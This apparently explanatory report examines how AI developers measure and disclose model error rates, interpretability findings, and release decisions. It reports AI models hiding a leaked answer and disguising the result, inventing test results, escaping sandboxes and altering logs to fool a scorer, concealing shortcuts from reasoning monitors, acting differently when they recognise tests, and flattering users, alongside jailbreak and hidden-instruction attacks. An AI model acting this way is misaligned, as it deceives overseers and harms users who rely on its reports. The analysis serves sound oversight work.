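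The descriptions can still contain invented details. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported only if it appears consistently, especially across several tokens. Anthropic also looks for confirmation from other methods.

### What the tools found before recent releases

Anthropic used text translation to find out how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers removed scenarios that openly referred to testing, then translated the model's activation just before each reply. They found signs of evaluation awareness, mostly unstated, in 7.6% of replies, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. They found such signs in roughly 0.3% of about 2,700 replies from real use inside the company.

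The result depends heavily on whether replies or conversations are counted. When Anthropic counted conversations, about 29% showed some unstated awareness. The comparison with internal use is also imperfect, because the test scenarios were more dramatic than everyday programming. Anthropic accepts that a model might more often mistake real work for a test when the stakes are high.

In one test scenario, the model worked as an assistant for a credit union, and a customer's questions about beneficiaries hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis contacts, and in its written reasoning it treated the customer as a person in distress. But the text translated from its activations described an AI safety test. Someone reading only the reply and the reasoning would have had no reason to doubt that the model would do the same for a real customer.

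Despite these findings, Anthropic still judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date. It saw no obvious difference in behaviour between the scenarios that produced the most unstated awareness and the others. The steering experiment partly supports Anthropic's judgement, because suppressing the awareness made the model only moderately worse. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

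Anthropic also used these tools to distinguish an accident from a deliberate act. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote an overly broad search that returned them, and they contained the answer to its task. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake. Features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer without disclosing the leak and widened its margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Anthropic hand-picked this and one other cover-up to examine in detail, so the cases can help explain the behaviour but can't show how common it is. Anthropic has not seen the behaviour in the final version.

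Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic looked for cases where the model's internal activity differed from what it had written. A Claude-based investigator that could translate activations into text reviewed records that other monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. It found ten patterns. In one, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that its second version "wins decisively" in its test runs. The model had no means of running the game, and the translated activations described an invented experiment. The same kind of false claim would matter in a hospital if a model said it had checked for drug interactions when it hadn't.

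Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, so it did not change its assessment. Because the investigator mostly saw records that were already suspicious, the work provides no estimate of how often the model invents results in ordinary use.

For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed records of Anthropic's automated tests, and a model scored how strongly the internal activity linked evaluation awareness to a choice the tested model had made. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

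*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure is hard to use. It suggests that recognising a test often influenced what the model did, but there is little information about whether the model behaved better or worse, or by how much. A hospital needs that information to decide how far to adjust a measured error rate. The steering experiment on Claude Mythos Preview shows that a developer can at least estimate the direction of the effect.

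### Why most alarms for rare failures are false

False alarms outnumbered real errors in the earlier example of a grader, and the problem is much worse for rarer behaviour. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the cases in which a model hides a failure and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 cases, a million cases would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
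|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No hidden failure | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All cases | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or 0.9%. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = *r* × sensitivity / (*r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × false alarm rate)

where *r* is how often the behaviour occurs. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

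The same detector does much better when the behaviour is common: if it occurs in one case in ten, 91% of the alarms are correct. This is a good reason to use interpretability on records that other monitoring has already flagged, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. A second detector also helps when the behaviour is rare. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 45% of the cases that both flagged would be real instances of the behaviour. The true share would probably be lower, because two tools that read the same activations are unlikely to be fully independent.

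A detector can save a lot of work even if most of its alarms are false. If a service handles 200,000 prescription renewals a day, with hidden failures in 20 of them, the detector would flag about 2,018 renewals, including 18 of the 20. At one minute each, pharmacists would need about 34 hours to check the flagged renewals, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 200,000. But if the service automatically refused every flagged renewal, it would wrongly turn away about 2,000 patients a day.

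The number of alarms is a very poor basis for estimating an error rate, even with the Rogan-Gladen correction described earlier. If the developer takes the false alarm rate to be 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected estimate is about 12 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Measuring the false alarm rate that precisely is especially hard when the alarm is meant to detect what a model has internally recognised. Developers still need representative tests with checked outcomes to find out how often a model fails.

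### How far developers can rely on these tools

The main argument for using interpretability is that it doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did, which the model may have altered. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked mainly from about 1,300 records of what the agents had written and done. The agents had looked for ways to alter these records because they believed a scorer would read them, and METR found successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

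Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither METR's report on the incident nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and as far as the reports show, nobody examined its internal activity. Henry sees this as a missed opportunity, but a simpler safeguard might have been enough. OpenAI stated that its usual monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

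It is also unclear how much the present tools could have contributed. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to practical safety problems. They warned that most existing techniques struggle with large models that work as agents and reason at length. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one influence on the change.

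Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift in December 2026. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, so the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on such tools. But Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

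The findings in the system cards support that caution. The probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the translated text, the features missed reasoning about a grader that the text appeared to reveal, and much of the work used early versions of the models. A worrying result from one of these tools is a good reason to investigate before release, particularly if a second method confirms it. Finding nothing worrying is much weaker evidence, because the tool may have missed the problem.

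Most hospitals and regulators can't repeat this work, because users of commercial models normally get only text, not activations. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, including the ability to steer them as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Without that access, evaluators may soon be unable to verify a developer's claim that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

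## How developers report error rates and uncertainty

Hospitals and regulators depend heavily on what a developer publishes about its tests. An error rate is much more useful when the developer also gives the number of trials, because readers can then calculate a confidence interval. Readers also need to know what counted as a failure, who graded the outputs and whether the model's usual safeguards were active.

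### What a reader can calculate

The table shows three results for recent models. The two for Anthropic's model come from Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The third comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which treat the trials as independent.

| | Mythos 5.2: missing known software flaws | Mythos 5.2: going outside a sandbox | GPT-6 Astra: serious unwanted actions |
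|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 10.4% | 3.1% | 34 actions |
| Comparison | Opus 5.5, 18.7% | Opus 5.5, 3.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 actions |
| Trials | 1,829 flaws | Probably at least 359 runs per model | 54,218 replayed tasks |
| Conditions | Opus 5.5's safeguards off | Deliberately weakened sandbox | An automated monitor flagged the actions |
| 95% interval | 9.1% to 11.9% | At widest, 1.7% to 5.4% | 0.045% to 0.088% of tasks |

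The first result comes from a test in which models look for already published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Pogorelec describes this as a relative increase of 10.2%, but Mythos 5.2 also missed 44% fewer flaws, which matters more to someone worried about errors. The difference of 8.3 points has an interval of about 6 to 10.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The interval would be wider if many of the flaws came from the same few programs. The models may also have read about some of the flaws during training, which the interval does not account for.

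A relative change is much harder to use without the starting rate. In early tests, Anthropic's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests to Claude Fable 5.2 than to its predecessor, with falls of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those were the only two categories, about three-quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55). But the figures don't show whether the safeguards previously blocked one request in ten or one in ten thousand.

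How often a model appears to fail also depends on the unit counted. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model misrepresented what a user had authorised, or otherwise worked around restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one task. If failures were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.01%, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would include at least one. The true share is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster, but it could still be far above 0.01%. The reported rate also excludes any failures the monitoring missed.

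Some percentages depend on a cutoff. The evaluation awareness score described earlier was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. Part of the increase could come from records that moved from 5 to 6. cheema criticises the card for confusing wording and incomplete disclosure of these results.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reports that the model tried to game its grading "in rare cases" during training, without giving a figure. The same document describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement.

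Hallucination rates from different developers' own tests are seldom comparable, because each developer chooses its own questions, grader and way of scoring abstentions. Artificial Analysis's benchmark of factual questions, described earlier, allows better comparisons because it uses the same questions and the same penalty for wrong answers for every model. But it doesn't measure how often a model makes false statements about a patient's own records.

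### A difference of 0.2 points

Anthropic's sandbox test shows why the number of trials matters. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run programs without affecting anything else. Anthropic weakened one to test whether its models would use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

With 1,000 scenarios per model, the standard error of the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be about 0.8 points. The 95% interval would run from 1.7 points in favour of Mythos 5.2 to 1.3 points in favour of Opus 5.5, so the test would not show which model is safer. If the scenarios were independent, a gap of 0.2 points would be statistically significant only with about 60,000 scenarios per model.

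Even with 100 scenarios per model, the interval for the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 would run from about 26 to 46 points. Mythos 5.2 is therefore clearly better than Mythos 5 on this test, but there is no good evidence that it is better than Opus 5.5.

Readers can work out the test's minimum size from the percentages, assuming that both models had the same number of runs and that Anthropic counted each run once. Each model must then have had at least 359 runs, because with fewer, no two whole numbers of violations would round to 3.1% and 3.3%. With 359, the models would have had 11 and 12 violations, a difference of one. The actual number of runs could be higher, and readers should not have to reconstruct it.

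### Which system the figure describes

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. As with Fable 5, blocked requests go to an older model, which is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. An error rate for Mythos 5.2 may therefore not apply to Fable 5.2 on these requests.

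One test of Fable 5.1 used web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. According to Anthropic's card for the model, 21 of the 29 successful attacks worked against a fallback model and only eight against Fable 5.1 itself.

Testers often evaluate models with safeguards turned off. Anthropic, for example, tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards in its products. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work but refused malicious requests least often. These results probably overstate the harm that users could do with the finished product, but they don't show by how much.

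The card reports that web attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time, and that none succeeded when Anthropic added a safeguard called auto mode. If the 29 successful attacks make up the 2.64%, there were about 1,100 attempts. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,100 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.27%. A hospital would want both figures, because the rate without auto mode shows how much it would depend on the safeguard.

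### Scores at the best setting

Developers can also run a model at several levels of reasoning effort and publish the best score. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra carries the notice "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", as Fortune (2026) reports. The best setting may differ from test to test, so there may be no single setting that produces all the published scores. More effort doesn't always raise the score. Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 because the model did best on one business simulation at "high" effort, not at "max" as the card had stated.

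Choosing the highest of several scores also exaggerates a model's ability. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% at each of five settings, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. If the five scores vary independently, the highest will average about 82.3%. The exaggeration is smaller when all five runs use the same questions, because a hard set of questions lowers every score. An ordinary confidence interval around the highest score does not correct for this exaggeration.

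Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that rerunning evaluations under different conditions is quick and better for marketing. They also said the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations. Reporting the maximum score is legitimate when assessing what a model can do at its best, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. But a hospital that will run the model at one setting needs the score at that setting.

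### What "low" and "very low" mean

For the gravest risks, developers usually publish a verbal rating instead of a rate. Anthropic rates alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. The rating changed several times in 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|
| June | Corrects the rating for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" |
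| July | Repeats "very low" for Fable 5 in the card for Opus 5 |
| August | Changes the overall rating to "low" in a new risk report |
| September | Keeps "low" for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
| November | Keeps "low" for Mythos 5.2 |

The June correction in a change log from Anthropic shows a weakness of such ratings. If a card gives 3% instead of 0.3%, a reader may notice that the number doesn't fit the data, but nobody outside the company could have calculated that "low" should have been "very low".

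The same word can also describe different things. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour in an automated audit as "low". The term "very low" referred instead to the chance of a catastrophe. A model could often misbehave in small ways and pose very little risk of catastrophe, or the reverse.

Anthropic bases its August rating on eight main claims and mostly states their likelihood in words. For example, it says that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these to mean 5% and 60% gets a 2% chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain (0.05 × 0.4). A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 75% gets 0.25%, one-eighth as much.

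Other fields have tried to reduce this ambiguity by assigning probability ranges to the words, but the ranges differ. US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for probabilities of 5% to 20%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for 0% to 10%.

The claim that unknown misalignment is very unlikely rests on four weaker claims, two that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". These are based on experience with earlier models, deliberately flawed training, the training these models received, and tests of the models themselves. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are largely independent. For example, if the probability starts at 30% and each of four independent pieces of evidence halves the odds, it falls to about 2.6%. If all four reflect the same observation, it falls only to about 18%.

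The August report mainly assesses Mythos 5, which already had a rating of "very low", and another model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The change to "low" could reflect Model 2, new doubts about the evidence, or both. It does not mean that anyone measured a higher failure rate. A rating can also stay the same when the evidence becomes weaker, whereas the interval around a numerical estimate would widen. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that it had less evidence for two of the supporting claims because its staff had used the model for less time, but it kept the rating at "low".

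Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, calls such assessments "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement without first stating what result would change it. Mowshowitz still thinks most of its decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the alignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low.

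Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about whether its models have crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says they haven't, citing as evidence that AI has not led to a sustained doubling of its pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. The best estimate is just below a doubling and the upper end is well above it, so a developer that sets a numerical threshold needs to decide in advance which of these to compare with the threshold.

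### Outside assessors and their right to publish

Outside evaluators can check a developer's account, but the developer often has some control over what they publish. The Mythos 5.2 card includes a summary of METR's tests. METR (2026) wrote the first draft under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's approval is a safeguard, but readers can't tell from the final text what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

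The evidence behind such a summary can also be limited. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran only a few evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. They concern its ability to do AI research, so they don't show how often it makes ordinary mistakes.

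Anthropic has since given METR more access and freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay matters most when a hospital or regulator has to decide before the report appears. The agreed scope may be the more important limit, because an assessor who is free to publish on one question can still lack access to the records needed for another.

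### What NIST and the EU ask for

In January 2026, NIST published voluntary draft guidance on benchmark tests, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). It recommends that evaluators analyse the statistical uncertainty in their results, share details of how they ran the tests, and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. A developer that followed it would give the number of trials behind a reported error rate such as 3.1%, and would avoid ranking two models on a difference that chance could explain.

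The European Union's AI Act will impose a legal duty, but a less detailed one. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A provider might therefore have to disclose that a prescribing system performs worse for patients with poor kidney function.

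Neither article expressly requires a confidence interval. A provider could declare 97% accuracy after 97 right answers out of 100 or 9,700 out of 10,000, although the 95% Wilson interval runs from 91.5% to 99% for the smaller test and from 96.6% to 97.3% for the larger one. The duty to declare accuracy falls on the provider of the high-risk system, which may be a medical software company that uses another company's language model. The software company would need to run its own tests, because the model's general system card does not report accuracy on the patients its software is used for.

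Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The later date would probably apply to software that renews prescriptions. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so Article 15 does not apply to the makers of autonomous weapons.

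### Brevity, secrecy and intervals

Developers have good reasons to leave some things out of a card. Published test questions can leak into training data, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Some records contain users' private information or trade secrets. Length is also a problem, because some cards already exceed 200 pages and few hospital managers will read one. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra summarises the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol in phrases such as "significantly safer" and refers readers to the full card.

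These reasons justify withholding questions and transcripts, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the number of trials. Stating that a model failed 31 of 1,000 scenarios does not reveal what the scenarios were, and it takes little more space than "3.1%".

Intervals around an error rate can make it look more certain than it is, because they leave out grading mistakes and the difference between tests and real use. Developers can state those limits beside the interval. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning would be more useful if it included the number of failure-free trials, because readers could then work out how high the failure rate might still be.

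Developers already do some of these calculations. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's but within the margin of error. A reader who knows the size of that margin can judge whether the test was precise enough to detect a decline that would matter.

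## How evidence becomes a decision to release

Whoever has the authority to release a model needs to know how often it fails and have a rule for judging which failures are acceptable.

### Limits and comparisons

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as one wrong dose in 10,000 prescriptions. The developer should compare this limit with the upper end of the confidence interval, not with the measured rate, because otherwise a bad model could pass if the test is short. A model with twice the allowed error rate has an 82% chance of making no errors in 1,000 prescriptions. By the rule of three, a model needs about 30,000 prescriptions without an error to show that it is within the limit.

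A developer can also require a new model to be no worse than the one it replaces. No test can show that two models are exactly equal, so the developer has to allow a small margin, and small declines within that margin can add up. If each of ten updates raises the error rate by 0.2 percentage points and still passes, the last version is two points worse than the original. Comparing every update with the original as well as with the version it replaces prevents this. A hospital can't use the "no worse" rule for its first model, and shouldn't use it if the old model was never good enough.

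The natural comparison for a first model is with the people now doing the work. Suppose doctors make errors in 2% of prescription renewals and a model in 1%. The model could still cause more injuries if its errors are more serious. If one in 100 of the doctors' errors causes serious injury, compared with one in 20 of the model's, then 10,000 renewals lead to two serious injuries with the doctors and five with the model. A fair comparison also needs the same cases and the same graders for both. A hospital may not know how often its own doctors are wrong.

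### Expected harm

Calculating expected harm brings in the number of uses and the severity of each error:

expected harm = error rate × number of uses × share of errors that nobody catches × average harm per uncaught error

A model that fails once in 100,000 uses and is used ten million times a day will fail 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. The table shows how much the harm depends on the other two factors. The figures are invented and based on an assumed rate of one serious injury for every 20 wrong doses that reach a patient.

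| Failure | Share that someone catches | Uncaught failures a day | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy sentence in an email | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong dose, with a pharmacist's check | 95% | 5 | 91 |
| Wrong dose, with no check | 0% | 100 | 1,825 |

Few people would hold back an email assistant over 100 clumsy sentences a day. The same error rate would be very hard to defend in a system that sends doses straight to patients, unless doctors' errors now injure even more people. If a pharmacist checks each dose, the decision could go either way, depending largely on how well the check works. A pharmacist who sees only one error in 100,000 prescriptions may stop looking carefully. If pharmacists caught 80% of the errors instead of 95%, injuries would rise from 91 a year to 365.

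Uncertainty about the error rate carries over into the estimate of harm. If the true rate could be ten times the estimate, so could the number of injuries. Expected harm is also an average, so it counts one disaster that injures 1,000 people the same as 1,000 separate injuries. Nobody can estimate the probability or severity of a possible catastrophe well enough to make its expected harm very informative, so developers rely more on argument.

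### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of a system is acceptable in a particular use. Google DeepMind (2025) calls it "an assessable argument", which implies that a reviewer can examine each step. A hospital might claim that a model for renewing prescriptions will cause no more injuries than the hospital's doctors do now. It could support this with four narrower claims: the model makes fewer than one error per 10,000 renewals, separate software blocks any dose above a fixed limit, pharmacists catch most other errors, and the hospital will quickly notice if the error rate rises. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, the hospital could slip fake prescriptions with wrong doses into the pharmacists' work and count how many they catch.

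A safety case can combine evidence that doesn't fit into a single error rate, but doubts about the separate claims add up. If a case rests on four independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. The people who write the case may also want to release the model, and they can't address a danger they haven't thought of. The method therefore depends on a reviewer who knows enough to find the gaps and has the power to refuse the release.

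### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each company makes the final release decision itself.

| | Main evidence | Who decides | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report, with feedback from staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
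| OpenAI | A review of safeguards by the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google | Capability tests and, above certain thresholds, a safety case | An "appropriate governance function" | Internal legal, compliance and safety reviews |

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make each decision, and the board and the Trust, a body of outsiders who elect some of the company's directors, normally learn of it afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that the model adds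 little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy originally committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in very capable models and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

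OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development too. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

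These rules have also changed. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". The company was rewriting its framework again in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

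Google treats a model below all its capability thresholds as an acceptable risk. If a model is above a critical threshold for misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether rival models with weaker safeguards can already do the same things. Google accepts that these assessments often involve subjective judgement. Its framework doesn't name the body that decides, but Google (2026) says elsewhere that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for its thin section on governance and its lack of external accountability.

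### Catastrophic risk and ordinary mistakes

The thresholds in these frameworks mostly concern severe harm that a model could cause or help someone cause, such as a biological attack. They don't cover how often it gives a wrong dose or misreads a contract. A model's limited capability could keep it below every threshold and also lead it to make ordinary mistakes more often.

For legal purposes, Anthropic's two examples of catastrophic harm are more than 50 deaths in a single incident and a billion dollars of damage. If a model's errors killed one patient a day, each in a different hospital, 365 people would die in a year without any incident coming close to 50 deaths. The legal definition also covers other large-scale harm, but its examples show how easily scattered mistakes could escape attention.

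None of the three frameworks sets a maximum rate for ordinary mistakes. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It promised to treat such problems as possible reasons not to release a model, but gave no maximum rate.

A single limit for a general-purpose model would be hard to choose, because the same model may recommend films and calculate doses. A developer could still publish separate limits for uses it advertises, such as medical advice. Until developers do, a hospital or its regulator has to set the limit.

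### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of what the model could do, not because it made too many mistakes. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could have used the same ability, so Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. It had also, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread use by its own staff.

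Anthropic's framework did not require it to withhold the model. The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and it states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. This shows a developer can be more careful than its written rules require. It also means the outcome depended on the judgement of a few people, who might decide differently next time.

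On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing that decision, Anthropic released a model of similar or slightly greater ability in two forms. Selected partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and the public got Fable 5 with them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic says the safeguards had improved. It doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch.

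The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and pass suspicious ones to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set them to block too much, accepting false alarms so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but they sent most questions on biology and chemistry to the older model.

The evidence for the safeguards was mostly failed attacks. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for a reward found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with one discovery per 333 hours of similar effort, and determined criminals could spend much longer. AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic claimed only that breaking the safeguards would take enough time and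 effort for it to notice and respond.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

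Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic complained on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. But the company was defending its own product, and a harmless bypass can still be a sign that a worse one exists.

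The two sides had no common way to settle the question because they had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily people can find them. An expected-harm calculation needs an estimate of severity as well as an error rate, and these scores would help provide it.

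Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. That claim matters more than the 99% figure because an attacker can keep trying.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had mistakenly trusted favourable test results that didn't measure sycophancy. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so tens of millions of people probably used the update.

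Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual benchmarks and safety tests, asked expert staff to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users to see how they reacted. The benchmark results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

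Users' reactions in the trial were poor evidence, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals. It believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial therefore probably favoured the fault that the training had made worse.

OpenAI had a written requirement that its models avoid sycophancy, but it did not test for sycophancy before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has an entire section on avoiding it.

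OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to give more weight to expert testers. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as hallucination, deception or unreliability, even if the evidence is hard to quantify and users like the model. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. These changes address what went wrong, but OpenAI didn't state how serious a problem must be to block a launch, so outsiders can't tell whether it should have blocked a later one.

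### When to wait

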